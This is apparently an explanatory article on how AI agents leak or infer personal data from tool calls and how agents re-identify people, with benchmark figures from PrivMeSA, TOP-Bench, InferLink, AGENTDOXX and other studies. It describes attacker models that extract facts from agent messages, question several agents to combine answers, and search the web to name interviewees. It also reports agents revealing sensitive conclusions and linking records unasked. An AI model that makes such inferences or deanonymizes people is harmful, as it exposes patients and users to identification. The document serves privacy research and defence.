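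A code also shows which results belong to the same patient. A day's log might hold four results for each of 30 patients. Without codes, each age band could go with any of 30 districts, 30 admission weeks and 30 diagnosis groups, giving as many as 27,000 combinations. Codes leave only one combination for each patient.

Giving the patient a new code for every call would achieve little in the bed planner's session, because the conversation shows that all four results are about the same person. New codes are more useful between sessions or hospital stays. Anyone trying to link two stays would then have to match them on the facts themselves, which is harder if those facts are common.

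### Linked visits in PrivMeSA

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivMeSA*, measured how far the count falls over several visits. They studied a small language model that runs inside a hospital and handles emergency cases. It can consult a stronger model outside the hospital, which plays several specialists. The specialists follow their instructions, but they may ask for more details, keep whatever they receive and share it with one another.

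If Q is everything the local model sends out during one visit, q(Q) the identifying facts in it and R the registry, the matching count for the visit is

k(Q) = |{p ∈ R : p fits q(Q)}|

For a patient with T visits, the linked count is the number of people who fit all of them:

k<sub>linked</sub> = |⋂<sub>t=1…T</sub> {p ∈ R : p fits q(Q<sub>t</sub>)}|

The registry was a real, de-identified set of 205,504 emergency patients and their 425,087 visits. A separate model, acting as the attacker, read all the outgoing messages from a visit and extracted facts such as age, vital signs, main complaint and how the patient arrived. The researchers then counted the patients with at least one visit that matched these facts, allowing a small tolerance for numbers. In one illustrated case, 9 of the 205,504 patients matched.

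Wang and colleagues compared three systems on 100 patients with three to ten visits each. Delegation only instructs the local model to protect privacy, for example by giving age ranges and describing vital signs in words. PAPILLON, an earlier method, rewrites each message before sending it. PrivMeSA trains the local model by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, for withholding personal details and for keeping the matching count high. It also stores general lessons from past consultations so it needs to ask less often. They treated a patient as re-identifiable at a matching count of ten or fewer, following a US government rule against publishing counts below 11.

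| Local model | System | Accuracy on clinical tasks | Median k, one visit | k ≤ 10, one visit | Median k, linked | k ≤ 10, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Delegation | 56.4% | 12 | 48% | 1 | 92% |
| Gemma 4 12B | PAPILLON | 52.6% | 7,265 | 1% | 1,183 | 8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | PrivMeSA | 59.2% | 7,916 | 0% | 3,588 | 0% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | Delegation | 42.5% | 4 | 74% | 1 | 99% |
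| Granite 4.2 8B | PAPILLON | 42.0% | 22 | 42% | 1 | 91% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | PrivMeSA | 58.3% | 5,762 | 0% | 3,548 | 0% |

Checking each visit separately would have missed much of the risk. With Granite, PAPILLON left 42 per cent of cases re-identifiable from one visit, but 91 per cent of patients once their visits were linked. With Gemma, linking raised the share from 1 to 8 per cent, even though PAPILLON's messages looked safe visit by visit. Privacy instructions did little to reduce the risk, because the local model readily answered the specialists' questions about jobs, employers and addresses.

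PrivMeSA's protection came from its training. Without training, the same system left 90 per cent of patients re-identifiable after linking. A version trained with specialists who never asked for personal information did little better, at 81 per cent, because it had not learned to refuse such requests.

Rewarding the model for a high linked count protected linked visits less well than rewarding it for a high count on single visits. In a shorter experiment with one specialist, the linked reward left 96 per cent of patients re-identifiable, against 61 per cent for the single-visit reward. The untrained model had already narrowed most patients to a single match, so its attempts all earned about the same linked reward and gave it nothing to learn from. To raise the linked count, it had to reveal less in all three visits at once, since one revealing visit keeps the whole intersection small. The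 single-visit count rose with every improvement, and making each visit less revealing also protected the linked record.

The zeros in the table depend on how the researchers counted. They left out visits where the attacker extracted a wrong fact, since the patient's own record then no longer fitted. Their matching rule may also make the linked counts too high. It requires only that a registry patient have some visit that fits each set of messages, so one visit can fit several sets. Someone who had seen seven consultations about a patient would know that the patient came at least seven times, whereas the average person in the registry came about twice. But few real attackers hold a registry of vital signs. Wang and colleagues present k as a measure of risk relative to this registry, not as a model of what any particular provider could do.

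### Estimating the count from free text

A free-text note may mention facts that no registry records, such as a hobby or a family event, so the number of people who match can only be estimated. In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) developed BRANCH, which makes this estimate using a language model's knowledge of population statistics.

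The model first lists the personal facts in a text and puts them in an order that makes the statistics easy to find. For a mother who works in technology in a certain town, it estimates the town's population, then the share of residents who work in technology, then the share of those workers who are mothers. It multiplies these to get k, the estimated number of people who match. At each step, the model decides which earlier facts affect the next estimate. For a test post by someone who was autistic and had social anxiety, ordinary step-by-step prompting used the general rate of social anxiety, 10 per cent, instead of the rate among autistic people, about 50 per cent, and that error alone makes k about five times too small.

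Zheng and colleagues tested BRANCH on Reddit posts and chatbot conversations, using reference counts that people had worked out from published statistics. The best version, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, came within a factor of five of the reference for 73 per cent of texts, compared with 59 per cent for step-by-step prompting. In about 12 per cent of cases, BRANCH overestimated the count by more than a factor of five, which is dangerous because it makes a risky text look safe. Ordinary prompting produced the worst errors, including an estimate of 2.5 million matches when the true number was one.

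An estimate that 50 people match can't establish that even ten do. Running the method several times helps show which estimates to distrust. With GPT-4o, 86 per cent of estimates were within a factor of five of the true number when repeated runs roughly agreed, but only 49 per cent were when the runs varied widely.

These counts also cover everyone in the world, so a description that fits 1,000 people may fit only one patient in the hospital registry. A count of one doesn't mean that any stranger could find the person, because Zheng and colleagues assume a searcher who already knows about the events in the text, such as a friend.

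Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, built a version that needs less computation because it ignores some of the relationships between facts. They point out that assuming independence often makes k too low, which errs on the side of caution. This happens when facts tend to occur together, like autism and social anxiety, but k comes out too high when they seldom do, like being in one's thirties and having a neurological condition in the hospital example. A more serious weakness is that their estimator falls back on 400 million, roughly the number of English speakers, when it lacks the information to estimate a population. A fact too unusual to appear in any statistics can therefore make a text look almost perfectly anonymous.

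Krčo and colleagues start from real US census profiles and have a model write texts around them, such as transcripts of medical appointments. An anonymisation tool cleans each text, and an attacking model guesses the person's details from what remains. Using only the correct guesses, they calculate the chance of a correct match in the US population with the method of Rocher and colleagues, so they don't rely on a model's guesses about the population. They treat a person as re-identified if that chance is above one in five, meaning fewer than five people match.

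In one test by Krčo and colleagues, the texts contained no names, addresses or other direct identifiers. The share of people re-identified after cleaning still rose for every tool as the number of indirect facts went from three to nine, and reached 60 per cent for Microsoft's Presidio. They deliberately chose profiles that were easy to identify, so ordinary texts should give lower rates.

Their counts have a firmer basis than BRANCH's only for the nine fields they took from the census, such as occupation and marital status. Neither method can reliably count the people who collapsed at a school concert in January. If a note contains a fact like that, it is safest to assume that it fits only one person.

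## Checking what a model can infer from combined results

The matching count covers facts that tools return, but a model can also infer facts that no tool returned. A patient who can attend physiotherapy only after four o'clock and asks to delay a procedure until the school holidays may well be a teacher. The hospital's registry has no column for occupation, so the count would stay the same even though this inference could help the agent find her name.

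### Inference from ordinary text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about getting stuck at a junction while waiting to make a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. To measure how often such inferences succeed, the researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles. They spent about 112 hours reading the comments and recording whatever they could work out about eight attributes: age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They could see which forum each comment came from and search the web in difficult cases, whereas the nine models they tested saw only the comments.

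GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5 per cent of the attributes, and one of its first three was right for 95.2 per cent. It did best on sex (98 per cent) and worst on income (63 per cent). The researchers estimated that a model did the work about 240 times faster than a person and at a hundredth of the cost.

The 85.5 per cent figure covers only attributes that a human reader had already inferred with reasonable certainty, about two per profile. The comments also came from forums likely to contain personal details. The figure therefore measures how well GPT-4 matched a careful reader when the comments held enough evidence for an inference, and it would be lower across all eight attributes of a random user.

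In a further test relevant to minimised data, Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser from Microsoft, which removed places, ages, organisations and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to 55 per cent. The anonymiser worked best on facts that users had stated outright, where overall accuracy fell from 85 to 44 per cent. For facts that a reader had to infer from clues, accuracy fell only from 78 to 64 per cent.

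The researchers could not publish real people's profiles, so others could not easily build on the work. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced a substitute called SynthPAI. GPT-4 wrote 300 fictional profiles, and language models played those people in 103 discussion threads, with instructions not to state their attributes openly. This produced 7,823 comments and 1,110 hand-checked attributes that a reader could infer. Forty volunteers who tried to tell the comments from real ones were right 51.9 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

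GPT-4 again did best of 18 models, with 76 per cent. Scores were about ten points lower than on the real data, partly because real people sometimes state their age or income. The fictional users also post less often than real Reddit users and write much shorter comments, according to *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025).

### Subtracting what a guess would get

Accuracy figures can mislead if one answer is much more common than the others. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) reports a test in which Claude inferred people's race from their posts with 79 per cent accuracy, the same score it would have got by answering "White" every time.

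Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for tool calls in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* They invented 1,000 users with 17 attributes each, and an agent used real tools to carry out four tasks for each user, one each in travel, health, shopping and career learning. An attacking model then read the calls and results from a task, but not the conversation. It got 26.3 per cent of the attributes right, compared with 18.0 per cent when it guessed without seeing any calls.

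That gain looks modest partly because four of the attributes were exact identifiers, such as phone numbers, and the model recovered only 35 of 16,000 of them. Without them, its success rate would be about 34 per cent. The rate over all 17 attributes rose as the attacker saw more of a user's activity, reaching 32.8 per cent when it could link the four tasks. Using a stronger model, GPT-5.5, helped little. It scored 27.8 per cent at about 23 times the cost of the default attacker.

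The attacker learned more from the agent's own queries than from the results. It scored 14.5 per cent with only the tool descriptions and the order of calls, 24.5 per cent with the results added, and 27.7 per cent with the queries added instead. A hospital that checks only what its tools return would miss the search terms that the agent sends to an outside provider.

Inference from real people's histories can be much more successful. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers removed messages that openly stated facts such as age, gender or religion, and asked Llama 3.3 70B to infer three attributes from the rest. They scored its answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when the model misses members of a group or wrongly includes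 other people.

| Attribute | Always naming the commonest group | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age band | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Country was sometimes easy to infer because many Brazilians wrote in Portuguese. For half of the users whose gender or country the model settled on correctly, the first 5 per cent of their history was enough.

The most revealing source depended on the attribute. Among 212 Indian participants who also donated their search and viewing histories, ChatGPT conversations revealed the most about education, Google searches about income, and YouTube searches about religion. So a designer can't use a single ranking of tools by sensitivity for every kind of inference.

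### Inference across tool results

These studies give a model everything at once and ask what it can infer, so they don't show whether an inference needed several results or only one. According to Lahjouji and Colaco, leakage that requires combining results is one of the two privacy risks that existing controls cover least.

Qiao and colleagues built a benchmark, TOP-Bench, to isolate it. Let I be the user's request, o<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>N</sub> the tool results and S a conclusion that the request does not call for. A case qualifies if it meets three conditions:

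1. S is sensitive.
2. No single result supports S. In symbols, (I, {o<sub>i</sub>}) ⊬ S for every i.
3. Some set M of at least two results supports S, so (I, M) ⊢ S.

Here, the symbol ⊢ means that a judging model finds strong support for S and an audit confirms it, rather than its usual meaning, logical proof.

The expense report for the user's manager, which concluded that the user might be looking for a new job, shows how the conditions work. Job-hunting is sensitive when the reader is the user's employer. Each of the four results has an innocent explanation. The restaurant charge could be for any meal, the lunch in the calendar could be with a client, the recruiter in the contacts could be an old friend, and the user may have searched for non-compete clauses while drafting a contract. Together, the calendar and the contact card show a lunch with a competitor's recruiter, which suggests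 job-hunting but could still be a lunch between old friends. Adding the web search makes job-hunting the most likely explanation. The risky combination is therefore calendar, contacts and search history. The bank charge adds little beyond confirming that the lunch took place.

In this example, the designer could simply remove the search history tool, because an expense report doesn't need it. TOP-Bench makes the problem harder because every result that contributes to the sensitive conclusion also contains something the task needs, so the agent can't do its job without collecting all of them.

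The researchers built each case backwards from a sensitive conclusion, using 356 kinds of conclusion taken from 65 laws, regulations and policy documents. They split the conclusion into two to five fragments, placed each fragment in a plausible tool result, and wrote a harmless request that needed all of those results. They added irrelevant tools to bring the total to six. A judging model checked every result alone and then the essential ones together. There are 1,000 cases, 250 each with two, three, four and five essential results.

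In the test, the agent first sees the request and descriptions of the six tools, and chooses which to call. It then receives stored results from the tools it chose and writes its answer. One judge decides whether the answer completes the task, and another decides whether it states or clearly implies S.

Qiao and colleagues tested six models: GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and two sizes of Qwen3 (32B and 235B). On average, the models completed 98.0 per cent of the tasks and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6 per cent. They differed little, with leakage ranging from 86.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 90.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Leakage increased with the number of results needed:

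| Results needed | Tasks completed | Conclusion revealed | Cases in which all six models revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.3% | 78.7% | 137 of 250 |
| 3 | 98.3% | 90.9% | 192 of 250 |
| 4 | 97.1% | 91.4% | 192 of 250 |
| 5 | 99.2% | 93.4% | 209 of 250 |

The models revealed more when the conclusion was spread over five results than when it was split between two, even though five might seem harder to piece together. This may be because a task with five essential results requires a longer explanation of how they fit together, though the study doesn't test this.

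Safe and unsafe responses can differ only slightly. For a background review, a user asked whether an anonymised record matched an identity check. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B called the same two tools and received the same results, one of which explained what a coded marker meant. GPT-5.4 reported that the records matched. Qwen3-32B also explained that the marker concerned custody and a court outcome, which the user had not asked about.

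Leakage stayed high when the researchers changed the set-up. With Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4, it was 85.5 per cent when the agent called tools one at a time and saw each result before choosing the next, as a real agent would. Prompting the agent to show restraint helped only slightly, and further training helped somewhat more.

Every case contains the risk by design, so the 88.6 per cent does not estimate how often agents leak in practice. The figure also depends on how the cases are written. On a separate set of 500 cases with less direct evidence, Qwen3-32B revealed 78.4 per cent of the conclusions, compared with 88.7 per cent on the main set. The leakage judge is given only S and the answer, so it does not account for whether the recipient may already know the fact. Some conclusions are fairly trivial. In one published case, the secret is that a person has "packet addressing signals" in a network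 trace. But leakage was almost as high, at 87.9 per cent, in the 59 cases that a model-assisted review rated most serious.

### Splitting the data between agents

The hospital could give each department its own agent with access to one tool, so that no agent holds a complete combination of the data, but someone who questions several agents could still combine their answers. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested dividing data between agents in 119 invented scenarios. In its opening example, one agent can link customer numbers to names, another has their purchase records, and a third has insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that John has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and infer that he may be worried about his heart.

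An attacking agent asked the agents that held the data a series of questions, which they could answer or refuse. Other questions led to harmless conclusions, so the researchers could check whether agents refused selectively. The table shows the results for answering agents that reasoned step by step but had no special defence.

| Model answering the questions | Attacker learned nothing sensitive | Harmless question not fully answered |
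|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 36.4% |

The two columns are identical for Qwen and Gemini. Both models stopped the attacker about as often as they failed on harmless questions, which suggests that they hardly distinguished these questions from attacks. GPT-5 did distinguish them, but still failed to stop the attacker in about three scenarios out of ten.

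Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for which agents to question and in what order, so the results approximate an upper limit for an attacker of that ability. The attacker was always Qwen3-32B, and a more capable model might succeed more often. Whatever the attacker's ability, an agent that sees only the questions put to it has little basis for judging what the combined answers will reveal.

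### An inferred fact becomes another quasi-identifier

An attribute that a model infers narrows the search for a person just as one returned by a tool does. Staab and colleagues describe how an attacker could identify the person behind a pseudonymous account by using a model to infer their location, sex and age from their posts, then searching voter records for people who match. The attacker could then link anything sensitive in the posts to a named person.

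At the hospital, about 12 other people still matched the patient after the first three calls. If the agent then infers from her appointment requests that she is a teacher, and 1 in 40 women of her age is one, the expected number of other matches falls from 12 to 0.3, and the chance that she is the only match is about 74 per cent. The registry doesn't record occupations, but a school's staff page or the news story about a Harbour teacher could confirm hers. A designer who counts matches only in the registry would still find 13 people, including the patient.

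One inference can also support another. In a second experiment, Duan and colleagues had the attacking model infer the attributes for which it found evidence in the tool calls, then guess the remaining attributes from those inferences alone. It got 21.8 per cent of the remaining attributes right, compared with 18.5 per cent without the partial profile. The gain is small, but only about 46 per cent of the first-stage inferences were correct, so the second stage often relied on wrong information.

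### Wrong inferences

A wrong inference leads away from the patient's record but can still cause harm, because it may lead to someone else's. If the agent wrongly infers that the patient is a teacher, there is about a 26 per cent chance that at least one of the 12 other matching women is a teacher, and the agent may mistake her for the patient. An agent could also copy a false guess about drinking or violence at home into a transfer request, where staff might treat it as part of the medical record.

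Such errors tend to affect people who don't fit a stereotype. Zaman and Garimella found that Llama classified 165 of the 360 women in their study as men, often because they had asked technical questions. It placed many Nigerians and Pakistanis in the United States or Britain because they wrote fluent English or had technical skills. It did not correctly identify the age band of any of the 59 participants aged 45 or over.

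More recent models can make similar mistakes with great confidence. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its author, a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman or a 45-year-old man. The boy had written the most formal answer. Claude Fable 5 made 94 per cent of the matches correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 63 per cent. The other three scored between 23 and 35 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. DeepSeek V4 scored lowest but had the highest average confidence, at 88 per cent.

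When the models had to estimate the boy's age without a list of options, the best was right only a third of the time. Lee chose three texts that defy expectations, so the study can't show how common these errors are. For five of the six models, higher confidence did not go with more correct answers, so a model's stated confidence is a poor way to decide which inferences to take seriously.

### Listing risky pairs and triples

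People are not very good at predicting what a model can infer. In a survey reported in *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026), 240 Americans did only a little better than chance at judging whether short texts would reveal personal facts. Privacy specialists might do better than these ordinary users, but testing combinations with a model is safer than relying on designers' judgment. The following procedure adapts TOP-Bench's conditions to a real set of tools.

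1. List the conclusions that an agent should not reach. For a hospital, these might include addiction, pregnancy loss and violence at home. Add facts that are harmless in themselves but help to find a name, such as occupation and employer.
2. Write realistic results from every tool for a group of invented patients. Each conclusion should be true of some patients and false of others. Include the codes, timestamps, free text and search queries that a real session would contain.
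3. Ask a capable model to judge each conclusion with no results at all, which gives the score for guessing. Then give it one result at a time. If a single result supports a conclusion, the designer needs to fix that tool first.
4. Repeat the test with every pair and then every triple. A combination is risky if the model does clearly better with it than with any smaller part of it. Record false conclusions that the model reaches repeatedly as well.
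5. Give the model all the results together. If it reaches a conclusion that no triple supported, remove one result at a time to find out which ones it needs. Half of TOP-Bench's cases need four or five results, so a search that stops at triples would miss them.

With four tools, a person could review all six pairs and four triples by hand. Twenty tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so a script has to run the tests. The tests should also cover repeated calls to one tool and the agent's web search, even though another company runs the search.

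Qiao and colleagues' list of common inference patterns can help reviewers decide where to look first. The patterns include a code in one result and its meaning in another, events that coincide in time and place, preparations for something that hasn't happened yet, contradictions between records, and signs of financial hardship.

For the hospital's four tools and a web search, the list might begin like this:

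| Combination | Possible inference | When it would arise |
|---|---|---|
| District + age band and sex | The patient is a soldier | The district consists mainly of an army base |
| Admission weeks for several stays + diagnosis group | Violence at home | The patient has repeated injuries |
| Admission week + diagnosis group + web search | The patient's employer | A local factory had a chemical leak that week |

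The second row belongs on the list because a hint of violence in a transfer request could affect where the patient goes next, even if the inference is usually wrong. Repeated injuries can also come from epilepsy or a contact sport.

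## How often agents name the right person

An agent that has worked out a patient's age, town and job still has to find her name without confusing her with someone similar. Researchers measure how well agents do this using recall, the share of all targets that the agent names correctly, and precision, the share of the names it gives that are correct. An agent that names 10 people out of 100 and gets 9 right has 9 per cent recall and 90 per cent precision. It fails to identify most of the 100, but any name it gives is likely to be correct.

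Published success rates range from about 0.1 per cent to 99 per cent. They vary more with who the targets were, how many candidates there were and how researchers decided that a match was right than with the agents used.

### Scientists who gave interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. The interviewer had asked the 125 scientists in the group to describe a recent project from first idea to final output.

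Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model to pick out the 24 scientists who mentioned published work. An agent with web search then looked for each publication, rated its confidence in each candidate and repeated the search until it found no new ones that it rated "very high". It gave that rating in seven cases, and Li accepted six after comparing the interviews with the publications. Those six are a quarter of the 24 interviews and about 5 per cent of all 125. A matched paper can have several authors, so not every match identifies a single person, though some of the works were theses, which have one author.

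Two other teams tried to re-identify people from the same interviews. Lermen and colleagues ran a web-searching agent on 33 scientists who had discussed past research. The agent proposed names for 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine to be correct. Ko and colleagues identified six scientists with a Gemini agent, but can't tell whether they are the same six that Li found, because neither team has disclosed the names.

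All three teams had to check matches by hand, since the dataset contains no names. If an interview and a paper agree on an unusual method, a timeline and the make-up of the team, the match is probably right. But nobody can count the errors among the matches the researchers accepted, and Lermen and colleagues say they can't fully verify their own figure.

Research projects are also unusually easy to trace, because scientists publish detailed accounts of them under their own names. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

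### Online accounts with known owners

Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on people who were not anonymous, so that they could check its answers. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and account handles. The agent then searched the web for the person described. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67 per cent), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for nearly all the others, so its precision was 90 per cent. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, it correctly named between 25 and 52 per cent.

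The researchers acknowledge that people who link a forum account to their CV are probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous. The summaries also kept employers, universities and the names of people the user knew, which a tool that returns minimised data would normally leave out.

The best-known figure from this work, 68 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision, comes from a separate matching method that runs several models in a fixed order, not from the agent's web searches. The researchers built this method because they couldn't control the number of candidates when the agent searched the whole web. It took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each owner's account in a pool of Hacker News accounts. At 90 per cent precision, it found 68.3 per cent of the owners in a pool of 1,000 accounts and 55.2 per cent in a pool of 89,000. A version of the older Netflix method, adapted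 to jobs, cities and schools, found 0.1 per cent.

Success depended heavily on how much each person had revealed. In another test, the researchers split the posts of 9,781 film fans into two profiles per person and tried to match them. At 90 per cent precision, the method matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

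In the LinkedIn test, every person had an account in the pool. A real attacker often looks for people who can't be found at all, and this lowers precision. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect. Let π be the share of targets who have a true match among the candidates. R is the share of those people whom the attacker names correctly, and W is the share for whom the attacker names someone else. F is the share of people without a match for whom the attacker gives a name anyway. Then

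Precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

An attacker's precision, the share of the names it offers that are right, falls as fewer targets have a match. Suppose an attacker names the right person for 50 per cent of targets who have a match (R), the wrong person for 5 per cent of them (W), and someone for 2 per cent of targets who have no match (F). Its precision is 91 per cent if every target has a match, 68 per cent if one in ten does, and 20 per cent if one in a hundred does. At the hospital, a patient has a match only if something on the web connects her name with the facts that the tools return. Most patients will have no match, so a name that an agent offers is much more likely to be wrong than the forum results suggest.

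An attacker can raise precision again by answering only when very sure. Lermen and colleagues report that one version of their method still found 9 per cent of the people who had a match, at 90 per cent precision, when only one target in 10,000 had one. That result is fragile because it requires fewer than about one false match per million people without a match, and the researchers tested only about 5,000 such people. If the true false-match rate were one in 5,000, the test would have a better than one in three chance of showing no false matches, and the real precision would be about 4 per cent.

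### Film ratings and small tables

Ko and colleagues tested agents on the Netflix data that Narayanan and Shmatikov had attacked. They drew three random pools of 1,000 subscribers each. For each target, they took between two and eight ratings from the subscriber's record, changed about half of them by one star and moved the dates by up to three weeks. The agent had to find the record the ratings came from. It could read files and run code, but couldn't search the web. The researchers knew the correct record for each target, so they could score every answer.

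| Ratings known | Older method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

The older method is usually quoted as scoring 56.0 per cent with two ratings. That version allowed dates to be off by only 14 days, although the researchers had shifted some by up to 21. The table uses the version that allowed 21 days, which is a fairer comparison, and GPT-5 is still well ahead. Claude 4.5 did worse than the older method with two ratings, and its results varied widely between pools. It often stopped with several plausible records, whereas GPT-5 used weaker clues to choose between them.

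The InferLink benchmark tests whether agents also link records when nobody has asked them to. It consists of 60 pairs of tables. Each table has ten rows and nine columns, and the two tables in a pair have five columns and one person in common. In a third of the pairs, the shared columns describe a person's habits, such as how often they return purchases. In another third, they describe times and places, and in the rest they describe both. The researchers counted a success if the agent identified the shared person at any point in the conversation.

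| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary analysis, with no mention of identity | 25–50% | 0–25% | 70–80% |
| Find anyone who appears in both tables | 40–65% | 80–90% | 85–100% |
| Find a particular person | 60–80% | 65–95% | 95–100% |

Each range covers the results for the three kinds of shared columns. There are only 20 pairs of each kind, so one pair changes a result by five percentage points.

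GPT-5 could usually find the shared person when asked, but seldom did so during ordinary analysis. Its low rate in the first row therefore reflects how it approached the task rather than a lack of ability, and could change with a different prompt or a newer model. Claude 4.5 made the link in about three-quarters of the ordinary analyses. The benchmark encourages linking because every task requires comparing two tables, which gives an agent a good reason to line up their rows.

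Small tables also make linking much easier. Suppose a combination of facts fits one person in 1,000. In a ten-row table, the chance that any of the other nine rows also fits is below 1 per cent, but in the registry, about 200 people would fit. InferLink is good evidence that agents link records unprompted, but weak evidence of how often they would link the right ones in a large database.

Ko and colleagues also returned to the AOL search logs, which covered about 650,000 users. They selected 40 long histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, and left out users who had searched for their own names. A Gemini agent with web search proposed identities, and the researchers accepted ten after checking them against public evidence. The identifying clues included business records, a profession combined with local institutions, and a competition that the person had entered.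 Because the researchers chose promising histories, ten out of 40 does not measure how often an agent could identify the average AOL user. The result does show that an agent can now repeatedly make the kind of identification that took newspaper reporters in 2006.

### Synthetic interviews about real people

Real interviews seldom come with names that researchers can check, so Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, used synthetic interviews about people whose names they knew. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people invite questions about their lives, and had linked to web pages about themselves. A language model extracted facts from those pages and wrote an interview with each person about using AI at work. The model described employers and publications without naming them, and reviewers removed identifiers that had slipped through. About half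 of the extracted facts ended up in the interviews. Thirty people tried to tell the synthetic interviews from Anthropic's real ones and were right 49.3 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

Wen and Li gave each agent a whole interview and told it to identify the interviewee. Most agents could run up to ten web searches. They removed r/IAmA pages from the search results but left other pages about the interviewee. They tested 15 configurations, which differed in the model, the reasoning setting and whether the agent could search. An answer counted as correct if the right name was anywhere in the agent's list of candidates.

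The best five configurations named the right person in 47.0 to 48.3 per cent of interviews. They used GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider monitoring their use. In 506 of the 822 interviews, or 62 per cent, at least one configuration found the right name.

These figures count any correct name on the list, so they overstate how well the agents would work for a user. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, for example, listed 2,087 candidates for the 822 interviews. In each of the six strongest configurations with search, only 18 to 45 per cent of the candidates were right. The rule for comparing names was also lenient and accepted any name that scored at least 0.80 on a standard measure of spelling similarity. By my calculation, "John Stone" would score 0.88 against "John Smith" and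 count as correct, though few wrong guesses are likely to be that close.

Filtering by the agents' own confidence ratings removed most of the wrong names. Among candidates that the same six configurations rated "high" or "very high", 89 to 97 per cent were correct. GPT-5.6 Terra on its highest reasoning setting named candidates with this level of confidence for 36 per cent of interviews, and about 94 per cent of those names were correct. An attacker with many targets could discard the doubtful answers and act on the rest.

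The models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy in Lee's test with the three exam answers, where they had nothing to check their guesses against. An agent has better reason to be confident when a web page matches an interview on several points. The ratings still mean different things in different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97 per cent of the time when it rated its confidence "very high", but only 44 per cent of the time when it rated it "high".

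Without web search, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still identified 15 to 28 per cent of the interviewees from what they had learned in training. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older model, identified 2.8 per cent. Even with search available, Kimi K3 often typed the right name into a query before any result had shown it. When Wen and Li reran those cases without search, it still got 81 per cent of them right. Blocking web search would therefore not fully protect a patient who is a public figure, though a patient who has seldom appeared online would be much less exposed to identification from training data.

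For the other interviewees, success depended on whether a search brought up the right page. Once the person's name had appeared in a result, agents identified them 91 per cent of the time. But even the best configuration brought up the name in only 53 per cent of interviews. Spending longer didn't reliably help, since the five best configurations took between 41 and 258 seconds per interview on average and did almost equally well.

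Professors were the easiest to identify. Averaged over all configurations, agents named 51 per cent of them with high confidence, compared with 6 per cent of actors. Wen and Li suggest that a university, a research field and a list of publications together identify one person, while many actors share the same film credits. The interviews may also explain part of the difference, because those with actors contained a smaller share of the facts on the actors' web pages.

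Newer models do far better than older ones. On a sample of 143 interviews that at least one configuration had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, was right 42.0 per cent of the time with search. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, reached 95.1 per cent. Part of that gap may be because GPT-4.1 Mini is the smaller model.

### Lower rates among real people

Wen and Li also ran an agent on all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, using GPT-5.4-mini. On the first pass, it was highly confident about 124 of them, but in 60 it had found the published dataset instead of a person, and in three it had found a business. The researchers then repeated the search up to four times for each remaining candidate and for a few more found later. They generally kept a match only if at least three of four runs named the same person, with high confidence in at least two. This left 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent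 of the interviews.

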